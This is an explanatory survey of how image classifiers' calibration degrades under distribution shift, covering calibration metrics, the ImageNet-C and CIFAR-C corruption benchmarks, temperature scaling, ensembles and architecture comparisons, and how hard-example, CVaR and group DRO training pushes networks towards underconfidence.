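# Calibration of neural networks under distribution shift after training on hard or perturbed examples

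## Calibration, distribution shift and worst-case training explained

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. A neural-network classifier outputs a probability for every class and predicts the class with the highest probability. That probability is the classifier's *confidence*. A classifier is *calibrated* when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence should be correct. It is *overconfident* when its confidence is higher than its accuracy and *underconfident* when its confidence is lower.

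Calibration matters when someone acts on the predicted probability and not just the predicted class. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, give the example of a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" is most likely right, but a doctor who knows the risk is 30% may choose a different plan of care.

Neural networks are rarely used on data exactly like their training data. For example, images may come from a different scanner, be taken in poor light, or show older patients. Any such difference is a *distribution shift*, and confidence that matched accuracy before the shift may not match it afterwards. One family of remedies makes training harder on purpose, by concentrating on the examples that are hardest for the network or by altering its inputs. Whether networks trained this way stay calibrated under shift is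 an empirical question, and most of the experiments so far use small image classifiers.

### Measuring calibration

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

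No finite test set allows a direct check of this, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two images share exactly the same value. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. In each bin $B_m$ they compare the average confidence with the share of predictions that are right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by how many of the $n$ predictions each bin holds:

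$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

*RMS calibration error* squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, groups expected calibration error (ECE), RMS calibration error and maximum calibration error into one family. An exponent sets how much weight large gaps between confidence and accuracy get. An exponent of 1 gives ECE, and 2 gives RMS calibration error. As the exponent grows without limit, the result approaches the largest gap, which is the maximum calibration error.

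The *Brier score* needs no bins. In the version that Fisch and colleagues use for several classes, it is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $a_i$, which is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat{p}_i - a_i)^2.$$

This score measures refinement as well as calibration. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) points out that it equals the square of the RMS calibration error plus refinement, which is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) over the confidence levels. Refinement is small when the classifier's confidence separates predictions that are almost certainly right from those that are almost certainly wrong. Other versions of the score add up squared differences over all the classes, and Lane notes that modern usage then divides by the number of classes, which makes the figure ten times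 smaller for a ten-class problem.

Here is a worked example with 1,000 test images and only two levels of confidence.

| Test data | Images | Confidence | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 800 | 0.95 | 94% | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Clean | 200 | 0.65 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Shifted | 600 | 0.95 | 78% | 0.17 | 0.102 |
| Shifted | 400 | 0.65 | 45% | 0.20 | 0.080 |

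ECE rises about tenfold, from 0.018 on the clean data to 0.182 under the shift. The classifier becomes less confident, as 200 images move from the upper confidence level to the lower one, but not by nearly enough. Mean confidence falls only from 89% to 83%, while accuracy falls from 87.2% to 64.8%. The Brier score rises from 0.094 to 0.235, and less than a quarter of that rise comes from calibration. The rest comes from refinement, which gets worse because the classifier is wrong more often at both levels.

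### Why figures from different papers do not compare

In the example, RMS calibration error is 0.024 on clean data and 0.183 under shift. With the same bins, it is never smaller than ECE, and how much larger it is depends on how uneven the gaps between confidence and accuracy are across bins. Here it is a third larger than ECE on clean data and almost the same under shift, so no fixed factor converts one to the other.

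Binning causes more problems than squaring. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, Hendrycks and colleagues use bins of 100 predictions each, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) uses 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. Wide bins average out real gaps between accuracy and confidence, which lowers the estimated calibration error. Narrow bins hold few predictions, so chance alone creates gaps, which raises the estimate.

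Minderer and colleagues calculate the upward error in the squared gap as the variance of confidence minus outcome within the bin, divided by the number of predictions there. For a perfectly calibrated classifier and a bin of 100 predictions at 50% confidence, the variance is 0.25 and the expected squared gap is 0.0025. The RMS error is therefore about 5%, although the true error is zero. At 95% confidence, it is about 2%. A shift that lowers accuracy can therefore raise the measured error somewhat even if calibration has not changed.

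Minderer and colleagues found that, in the BiT family of image networks, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, for the squared error, the bias from binning becomes negligible only if the number of bins stays small relative to the number of test examples. Lane lists a related problem, that the same model's ECE shrinks as the test set grows.

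Language models add another difficulty because their stated confidences cluster on a few round values such as 90, 95 and 100. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms depending on whether it was computed with 10 or 20 bins. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes a review by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues that calls the choice of bins "fairly arbitrary" and warns that it lets an analyst fudge results, intentionally or not.

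*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) points out that errors can also cancel inside a bin. Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.80 to two equally large groups of images and is right on 90% of one group and 70% of the other. The bin as a whole is 80% right, so it contributes nothing to ECE. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, a correction that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it cut ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but the error computed class by class fell only from 0.224 to 0.181.

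The comparisons worth trusting are those between methods within one paper, on the same test set and with the same bins.

### Kinds of shift and the corrupted test sets

In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct class stays the same, as when fog covers a road but the signs keep their meaning. In a *label shift*, some classes become more or less common but each class looks the same, as when a disease spreads. In a *subpopulation shift*, the same groups occur in training and in use, but in different proportions.

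Most of the experiments rely on an artificial covariate shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images of ImageNet and applied 15 algorithmic corruptions to them:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
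- digital damage: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C applies each corruption at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the data, and every image keeps its original label. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same treatment to the test sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 10,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. The shift is severe. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an error rate of 22% on the usual ImageNet test set and 64% on ImageNet-C.

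Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to train on other data and keep the ImageNet-C corruptions for testing. Earlier work had found that networks trained on one kind of blur do not cope with other kinds, so testing a network on corruptions it was trained on would show little about how it handles unforeseen ones. They also stress that the benchmark measures average performance over corruptions that do not depend on the classifier, whereas an adversarial test searches for the small change that most harms a particular classifier. Testing worst-case training on ImageNet-C therefore shows whether training on deliberately hard changes helps with changes that were not chosen for their difficulty.

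Calibration results on small images may not hold for larger ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier paper on ImageNet-C, found that results on 32 × 32 images did not predict robustness on larger images. That finding concerns robustness to corruption in general, not calibration specifically, but much of the calibration evidence comes from images of that size.

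### Underconfidence that a shift cancels

A classifier that outputs a confidence of 0.75 for every image and is right on 90% of the clean ones is underconfident, with an ECE of 0.15. If a shift cuts its accuracy to 75%, ECE drops to zero because accuracy now matches the confidence, which has not changed. A stronger shift that cuts accuracy to 60% brings ECE back to 0.15, this time from overconfidence.

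Minderer and colleagues found this pattern in a family of real networks, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was underconfident on clean ImageNet images and whose ECE improved as the corruptions grew more severe. They do not count this as better calibration, because the networks are biased towards one high level of shift and are poorly calibrated at other levels.

A low ECE under shift therefore means little without the clean ECE and the accuracy. Accuracy is also needed because, as Fisch and colleagues mention, a model that predicts the overall frequency of the outcome for every input is calibrated but cannot tell inputs apart.

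### Temperature scaling, label smoothing and deep ensembles

Three techniques turn up again and again in the experiments, either as rivals to harder training or in combination with it.

*Temperature scaling* corrects a network after training. A network computes a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the vector of scores $z$ into probabilities. Guo and colleagues divide all the scores by one number $T$ first:

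$$\hat{q} = \max_k \, \text{softmax}(z / T)_k.$$

With two classes and scores of 3 and 0, the confidence is 0.95. Dividing the scores by $T = 2$ lowers it to 0.82. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues choose the $T$ that gives the best likelihood on held-out data, and on one CIFAR-100 network this reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. They assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution, which is false under distribution shift. The method is still useful as a diagnostic. Minderer and colleagues rescale every network on clean data before comparing networks under shift, and this removed the apparent advantage of EfficientNet-NoisyStudent.

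*Label smoothing* changes the labels used in training. Ordinary labels put 100% on the correct class. Smoothing takes a small part of that, say a tenth, and spreads it evenly over all the classes, so with ten classes the correct one gets 91% and each of the others 1%. This trains the network to be less confident. Minderer and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of smoothing and tested them on ImageNet-C. Before temperature scaling, networks trained with some smoothing always had the lowest ECE, but the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling on clean data, the networks trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. These results suggest that smoothing mostly lowers confidence by a fixed amount, which reduces ECE when the shift makes the network overconfident by about that amount.

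A *deep ensemble* averages the probabilities of several networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) uses five by default, which takes five times as much training as a single network. Each network trains on the full data set, from a different random starting point and with the examples in a different order. Averaging lowers confidence where the networks disagree. For example, if three of them give a class 0.9 and two give it 0.2, the ensemble gives it 0.62. Unlike a single temperature, this correction varies from image to image.

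### From average loss to the worst case

Training adjusts a network to reduce its *loss*, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Each example has its own loss, and there are different ways to combine them. If five examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 4.0, ordinary training minimizes their mean, 1.0. *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (Fan, Lyu and colleagues, 2017) minimizes the mean of the *k* largest losses, which is 2.3 here when *k* is 2. When *k* is 1, this is the maximum, 4.0, which depends on a single example that may have a wrong label.

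*Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) minimizes the highest expected loss over a set of distributions near the training data. Minimizing the mean of the *k* largest losses is a special case, in which the set contains every reweighting of the training examples that gives no example a weight above 1/*k*.

All of these objectives leave the inputs as they are. *Adversarial training* changes them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the objective as

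$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Bigr],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $x$ for an input with label $y$, and $S$ for the set of allowed changes, for instance all those that alter no pixel by more than a small amount. The maximum sits inside the average. Every example still counts equally, but each appears in the most damaging version that the search can find.

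In theory, these choices should affect calibration. Suppose ten images look the same to the network, nine with label A and one with label B. With the usual logarithmic loss, minimizing the mean leads to a probability of 0.9 for A, which is calibrated. Minimizing the mean of the five largest losses leads to 0.8, and minimizing the maximum leads to 0.5, as if the two labels were equally common. So emphasis on hard cases should push a network towards underconfidence on data like its training data, and a distribution shift may then cancel this effect.

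Large networks do not follow the theory closely, however. Guo and colleagues observed that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by raising its confidence, which pulls the other way. Which of the two effects wins has to come from experiments, and these address seven questions:

1. How much calibration do ordinarily trained networks lose as the shift grows, and does the type of network matter?
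2. Does training only on the examples with the largest losses improve calibration or damage it?
3. AugMix trains on random blends of altered copies of an image. Does this keep networks calibrated on corruptions they have never met, and does it help to pick the hardest blends?
4. Does adversarial training preserve calibration under shift, and does it help to soften the labels of examples that are easy to attack?
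5. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. What happens to calibration when researchers combine it with DRO?
6. If the classifier itself stays fixed, can a second model learn from badly calibrated perturbed data when to withhold the classifier's answer, while keeping *coverage*, the share of inputs that still get one, at a useful level?
7. Do the results hold for shifts that arise naturally, and for language models?

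## How ordinarily trained networks lose calibration under shift

Ordinary training usually produces networks that grow more overconfident as their test images get worse. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured this for several methods at once, and later papers reuse their test design. They trained ResNets, a convolutional design that slides small filters over an image, with 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. The training images were clean apart from random flips and crops. The test images had 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. The comparison covered:

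- a single network with no correction
- the same network after temperature scaling on clean held-out data
- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at test time and averages many predictions
- stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of values for each weight and averages predictions over weights drawn from those ranges
- versions of the last two methods that treat only the final layer this way
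- deep ensembles of ten networks

Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, recomputed ECE from the predictions that Ovadia and colleagues released. The single CIFAR-10 network had an ECE of 4.6% on clean images. Its ECE, averaged over the corruptions, was 9.8%, 13.9%, 18.3%, 23.6% and 31.5% at severities 1 to 5. This was about twice the clean value at severity 1 and almost seven times the clean value at severity 5.

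The table shows Ovadia and colleagues' median ECE over all 80 corrupted test sets and Krishnan and Tickoo's mean ECE at severity 5.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, severity 5 | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.315 | 0.102 | 0.194 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.199 | 0.072 | 0.160 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.241 | 0.043 | 0.153 |
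| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.161 | 0.032 | 0.088 |

At severity 5, ensembles had about half the calibration error of a single network. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated at medium and high severities, so size alone does not explain the improvement. Most of the gain came with the first five networks. Calibration was still poor, however, and the confidence of a ten-network ensemble was off by 16 percentage points on average on severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

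Ensembles did not have this advantage on every kind of data. Ovadia and colleagues also trained a network to predict clicks on 37 million online advertisements, and simulated a shift by replacing some of the categories in the data with random ones. The median ECE was 0.097 for a single network, 0.100 for an ensemble and 0.085 for dropout. Temperature scaling raised the ECE to 0.113.

Changing the training objective can help as much as averaging. Krishnan and Tickoo added a penalty for confident wrong predictions and uncertain correct ones. With variational inference on ImageNet, this cut ECE at severity 5 from 11.9% to 5.4%, below the ensemble's. For a single CIFAR-10 network, the penalty lowered it only from 31.5% to 23.2%.

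### Why a temperature fitted on clean data fails

In temperature scaling, the temperature that suits clean images is less suitable for corrupted images. The method cut the median ECE on CIFAR-10 by about 60%, but it cut the ECE at corruption severity 5 by only 37%. On ImageNet, the reductions were 29% and 18%.

If a two-class network gives scores of 3 and 0 to a group of images and is right on 82% of them, a temperature of 2 makes its confidence match its accuracy. The right temperature rises to about 7.4 if a corruption lowers accuracy to 60% without changing the scores. Someone with enough labelled examples of the corrupted images could fit that temperature, but often nobody has labelled data for the shifts that cause trouble.

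Real networks do become less confident on corrupted images, but their confidence falls less than their accuracy. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (Tian, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) reports results on CIFAR-100 for a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more filters per layer. Its accuracy was 79.8% on clean images and 50.5% on corrupted ones, and its ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.239. If nearly all of that calibration error is overconfidence, mean confidence fell by only 14 points, from about 88% to about 74%, while accuracy fell by 29.

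### Feature norms that do not respond to the shift

Tian and colleagues trace the slow fall in confidence to the network's last layer. By that point the network has turned the image into a vector of features $x$. The last layer holds a weight vector $w_y$ for each class $y$, and the score for the class is

$$z_y = \|w_y\| \, \|x\| \, \cos\phi_y,$$

where $\phi_y$ is the angle between the two vectors. The length of the feature vector, its *norm* $\|x\|$, multiplies the scores of all classes equally. It therefore cannot change which class wins, but it does change the confidence, just as a temperature does. A large norm acts like a low temperature and gives a confident prediction. If the norm shrank whenever an image was hard to read, the network would in effect choose a suitable temperature for each image.

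During training, larger norms keep lowering the loss on images that the network already classifies correctly. Training therefore does little to encourage small norms, and the network learns to produce large ones for all inputs.

To check this, Tian and colleagues tracked a ResNet during training on CIFAR-100, measuring it on clean images and on the same images with Gaussian noise. The average norms for the two sets stayed close, while the average cosines moved apart. ECE rose fastest while the norm was growing and the cosine was almost flat. Across four ResNets and three corruptions, norm and ECE rose together. These are correlations, and many things change at once while a network trains.

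A better test is to change the norm. Removing it altogether made calibration much worse on CIFAR-10. ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.893 with the same accuracy, because the remaining scores were too small to give any class a high probability. Tian and colleagues instead split the norm into a learned constant shared by all images and a part that varies from image to image. Training can lower the loss by adjusting the constant, which leaves the other part free to respond to the input. After training, they adjust the constant on clean held-out data and shrink it for images whose variable part is small.

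This lowered the Wide ResNet's ECE from 0.153 to 0.067 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and from 0.239 to 0.081 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy stayed within two points of the ordinary network's. Deep ensembles had ECEs of 0.087 and 0.138, respectively. In a network trained this way, the variable part of the norm fell from 0.73 on clean images to 0.28 under Gaussian noise, and it followed accuracy closely across corruptions. These results are good evidence that unresponsive norms contribute to overconfidence, but they don't show how much, because some of the gain may come from the adjustment on held-out data, which the ordinary networks did not have.

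### Which networks held up better in 2021

Minderer and colleagues asked whether newer designs have the same problem. Their main comparison covers eight families of image networks, with 8 million to 937 million parameters. All except CLIP were trained on ImageNet, most after a first round of training (*pretraining*) on other data.

| Family | Design | Parameters, millions | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
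| AlexNet | convolutional | 62 | none |
| SimCLR | convolutional | 26–384 | images without labels |
| ResNeXt-WSL | convolutional | 88–829 | social media images with hashtags |
| EfficientNet-NoisyStudent | convolutional | 8–67 | labels from another network |
| BiT | convolutional | 26–937 | large labelled image sets |
| CLIP | convolutional or transformer | 26–88 | images with text |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | transformer | 87–633 | large labelled image sets |
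| MLP-Mixer | neither | 60–590 | large labelled image sets |

A vision transformer splits the image into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. MLP-Mixer also splits the image into patches but combines them with simpler layers. On ImageNet-C, ECE and error rate generally rose with corruption severity, but ECE rose more slowly for these two families than for the others. This difference remained after temperature scaling on clean data, so better initial confidence levels do not explain it.

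In most families, the larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than the smaller ones on clean images but better calibrated on severely corrupted images. On clean images, for example, the largest ViT had an ECE of 0.017, compared with 0.010 for the smallest, although it made far fewer mistakes.

Across the families, accuracy and calibration declined together. Some of this decline is unavoidable because random noise in a network's outputs harms both. But families with a good combination of accuracy and calibration on clean images kept it on other test sets. This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, who found that good calibration on clean data does not usually carry over to shifted data. However, they mostly held the architecture fixed and varied the method of estimating confidence, while Minderer and colleagues varied the network.

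When accuracy and calibration conflict, accuracy may matter more to the user. Minderer and colleagues considered a system that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. They compared two BiT networks, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network had a lower overall penalty whenever the system declined up to 70% of the time.

Minderer and colleagues speculate that ViT and MLP-Mixer succeed because of their architecture, in particular because they lack convolutions, which build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Their comparison cannot settle this, because most of the networks had already been trained by different groups and differed in architecture, size, pretraining data and training recipe at once. They did test the amount of pretraining data separately, in BiT. With 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300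 million pretraining images, the smallest BiT network had an ECE after temperature scaling of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. But this test used clean images and a single convolutional family, so it does not show whether pretraining protects calibration under corruption.

*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) also found that a ViT was better calibrated than a ResNet when the brightness of ImageNet photographs was raised or lowered by up to 50%. This agrees with the 2021 result, but neither result separates the effect of architecture from that of training.

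### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer networks do not fully follow the 2021 pattern. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin transformer on 19 ImageNet-C corruptions. As expected, the ECE of the three older networks rose with every step in severity. The recent networks were underconfident on clean images, and their ECE fell as the corruption grew. On clean images, ConvNeXt had higher accuracy than the ViT (86.2% against 81.8%) but also a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038).

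Much of this improvement comes from the cancellation of underconfidence that Minderer and colleagues had seen in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, but not all of it does, because Hekler and colleagues also found that confidence moved less relative to accuracy in the recent networks than in the older ones.

Temperature scaling can harm the calibration of such networks. When fitted on clean images, it raises an underconfident network's confidence, and that extra confidence is misplaced under a severe shift. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly reports that temperature scaling increased ECE in networks for satellite images once synthetic cloud reached severity 4.

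The latest figures come from *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026). Its method leaves the network unchanged and pulls the network's scores towards a fixed fallback when an image's features lie far from those of the training images. It uses only clean held-out data to learn how strongly to pull the scores. The table gives ECE on clean images and at severity 5.

| Network | Correction | Clean | Severity 5 |
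|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | none | 0.058 | 0.028 |
| | temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.101 |
| | TrustMix | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | none | 0.063 | 0.288 |
| | temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.225 |
| | TrustMix | 0.033 | 0.192 |

On corrupted ImageNet images, TrustMix was not clearly better than using the ViT unchanged. Its advantage is that it kept ECE low on both clean and corrupted images.

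These results weaken the case for architecture as the main cause. ConvNeXt is convolutional, yet its calibration held up under corruption, while the Swin transformer's did not. BEiT and ViT have similar designs but behaved in opposite ways. Even ViT-B/16 became worse calibrated under corruption in Hekler and colleagues' tests and better calibrated in Ziomek and colleagues' tests. Training is the likelier explanation. Hekler and colleagues lean towards extensive pretraining on similar images, partly because ECE rose with the error rate again after they retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions. They did not vary pretraining, data augmentation and architecture one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

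The older pattern persists in small networks trained from scratch, which most experiments with harder training use. The Wide ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 rose more than fourfold at severity 5, and neither correction brought it below 0.19.

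## Training on the examples with the largest losses

In theory, a network that trains only on the examples with the largest losses becomes underconfident on data like its training data. Measurements match this prediction on some data sets, with an expected calibration error (ECE) as high as 41%, but on others the ECE hardly changes or falls. The effect probably depends on how often similar inputs have different labels and on whether the network can memorize those labels.

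### Two ways to select hard examples

Fan and colleagues designed the average top-*k* loss for data in which a small cluster of examples follows a different pattern from the rest. Ordinary training can sacrifice such a cluster because it adds little to the mean loss. Sorting the whole training set at every step would be slow, so they rewrite the mean of the *k* largest losses with a threshold $\lambda$:

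$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell_{[i]} \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\Bigl\{\lambda + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\ell_i-\lambda,\,0)\Bigr\},$$

where $\ell_{[i]}$ is the *i*-th largest of the $n$ losses. The best threshold separates the *k* largest losses from the others. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw one example and compute its loss.
2. If the loss is above $\lambda$, update the model to reduce the loss, and raise $\lambda$ a little.
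3. Otherwise skip the example and lower $\lambda$ a little.

The sizes of the two changes to $\lambda$ are such that, in the long run, a fraction *k*/*n* of the examples lies above it.

This procedure suits simple models. Kawaguchi and Lu (2020), in *Ordered SGD*, consider it unusable for deep networks and propose a small change to the usual training method instead. That method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), updates the network on one random batch of examples after another. Ordered SGD works as follows:

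1. Draw a random batch of *s* examples.
2. Compute the loss of each and rank them.
3. Update the network on the mean loss of the *q* highest-ranked examples and ignore the rest.

The two methods minimize different objectives. The average top-*k* loss gives equal weight to the *k* hardest examples in the whole training set and no weight to the others. Ordered SGD ranks examples only within their batch, so an example of medium difficulty counts whenever enough of the others are easier. An example's average weight therefore declines smoothly from the hardest in the training set to the easiest. With batches of two and *q* = 1, the weight falls linearly from twice the average to zero. With batches of 64 and *q* = 32, the decline is close to a sharp cut-off. An example that is easier than 40% of the training set gets about 1.9 times the average weight, and one that is easier than 60% gets about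 0.1 times.

Kawaguchi and Lu start with ordinary training and select more strictly as the network improves. With batches of 64, *q* drops to 32 when training accuracy reaches 80%, to 16 at 90%, to 8 at 95% and to 4 at 99.5%. Test error fell in all 18 of their main comparisons. With an 18-layer ResNet and augmented training images, for example, it fell from 8.1% to 7.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.0% to 28.3% on CIFAR-100. These comparisons did not measure calibration.

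### CVaR, group DRO and Just Train Twice

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the mean loss of the worst fraction α of a distribution. The average top-*k* loss is CVaR on the training set, with α = *k*/*n*. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a game in which an adversary gives the worst fraction α of the examples 1/α times their normal weight and gives the rest zero weight. Selecting the examples with the largest losses in each batch approximates this weighting.

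*Group DRO* restricts the adversary to whole groups of examples. In the setting of *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), the training data are a mixture of groups with distributions $P_g$, and the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\bigl[L(\theta,x,y)\bigr].$$

Training on the groups with the largest losses requires group labels, but *Just Train Twice* does not use them during training. It trains an ordinary network, uses that network's mistakes to find examples that probably belong to groups on which it performs poorly, and then trains a second network with those examples weighted more heavily.

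All these methods reweight existing examples. Later cases apply the same idea to whole perturbed data sets and to Wasserstein DRO, which allows changes to the examples.

### Why selection should lower confidence

The earlier example of ten images that look alike extends to any α. If a set of inputs all look the same to the model and are labeled positive 80% of the time, the model has to give them all the same probability $p$ of being positive. With the logarithmic loss, positive examples have a loss of $-\log p$ and negative ones a loss of $-\log(1-p)$, so the negative examples have the larger loss whenever $p$ is above 1/2.

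CVaR averages the loss over only the worst fraction α of examples. If α is at least 0.2, this fraction contains all the negative examples, and positive ones fill the rest. Negatives then make up 0.2/α of the examples in the average, compared with 0.2 of the full dataset. Logarithmic loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the label frequencies in the average, so the model predicts a probability of $1 - 0.2/\alpha$ for the positive class.

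That holds only while the result is above 1/2. If α is smaller than 0.4, the negative examples make up more than half of the selection, which pulls $p$ down. Once $p$ falls below 1/2, however, the positive examples have the larger loss, and they fill the selection and pull $p$ back up. The model settles at 1/2. Altogether,

$$p = \max\Bigl(\tfrac12,\; 1-\frac{0.2}{\alpha}\Bigr).$$

| α | Negative share in the worst distribution | Predicted probability of positive | Underconfidence on the original data |
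|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 or less | 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The model is calibrated for the worst distribution in the set. At α = 0.5, the minority label makes up 40% of that distribution instead of 20%. The prediction of 0.60 is exactly right if the data shift in this way, but 20 points too low if they don't shift.

Ordered SGD has a similar effect. For inputs that are positive 80% of the time, with batches of two and *q* = 1, the negative examples get 36% of the weight and the predicted probability of "positive" is 0.64. Just Train Twice can push this probability below 1/2 because it fixes its weights in advance. If the first network predicts "positive" for all these inputs, the negative examples are its mistakes. Giving them ten times the normal weight raises their share to 71%, and the second network predicts "negative"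 for all these inputs. A weight of four would put the predicted probability at 1/2.

Real data sets mix clear and ambiguous inputs. Solving the same problem for such a mixture gives a single ceiling on confidence. The model's confidence matches the true probability where that is below the ceiling, and equals the ceiling on all clearer inputs. Suppose half the inputs are always positive and the other half are positive 80% of the time, so that 10% of all labels are negative. At α = 0.25, the ceiling is 1 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.6, so the model's confidence is only 0.6 even on the inputs where it is always right.

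Reweighting changes the predicted probabilities only if it changes the mix of labels among inputs that look alike. For instance, group DRO with groups defined by hospital need not harm calibration if the model can identify the hospital from the image. If the groups also depend on the label, as they do in many benchmarks, a rare label gains weight and its predicted probability rises.

The derivation rests on four assumptions:

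- There are two classes, and training uses the logarithmic loss.
- The model can give any probability to inputs that look different, but has to give the same one to inputs that look the same.
- Training reaches the minimum of the objective.
- The training set is large enough for label frequencies to match true probabilities.

### Classification calibration

Fan and colleagues prove that their loss can be "classification calibrated", which is a different property from calibrated confidence. A loss function is classification calibrated if minimizing it means predicting the more likely class for every input. The predicted probability only has to fall on the correct side of 1/2, so a prediction of 0.6 is acceptable when the true probability is 0.8.

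Their theorem shows that the loss can be classification calibrated only if α, the fraction of examples that count, is at least the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. It is certain to be calibrated in this sense if α exceeds the lowest achievable expected loss (scaled so that a prediction of 1/2 has a loss of 1). For the inputs above, these bounds are 0.2 and 0.72, and the derivation gives an actual limit of 0.4. At α = 0.5, the loss is therefore classification calibrated, but the predicted probability is still 20 percentage points too low.

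### Networks that can fit every label

A large network can avoid the conflict that the derivation depends on. If small details distinguish the images, the network can memorize each label and assign it a confidence near 1. Every training loss then approaches zero, as do the mean, the mean of the *k* largest and the maximum. A network that minimizes one of these objectives also minimizes the others, so reweighting no longer determines which probabilities it learns. Selection can still affect the result by changing the order in which the network learns, but it does not force confidence down.

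Group DRO has the same problem. When a network fits every training label, its training loss is almost zero in every group, so there is no worst group to improve. It may still do badly on new examples from a small group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* shows that networks with very many parameters perform much worse on test data than on training data unless they are sufficiently regularized. Regularization, such as penalizing large weights or stopping training early, keeps the network from fitting every example, so it again has to trade off one group against another. Regularization also limits how confident the network becomes, which makes it hard to tell whether a change in calibration comes from the reweighting or from the regularization.

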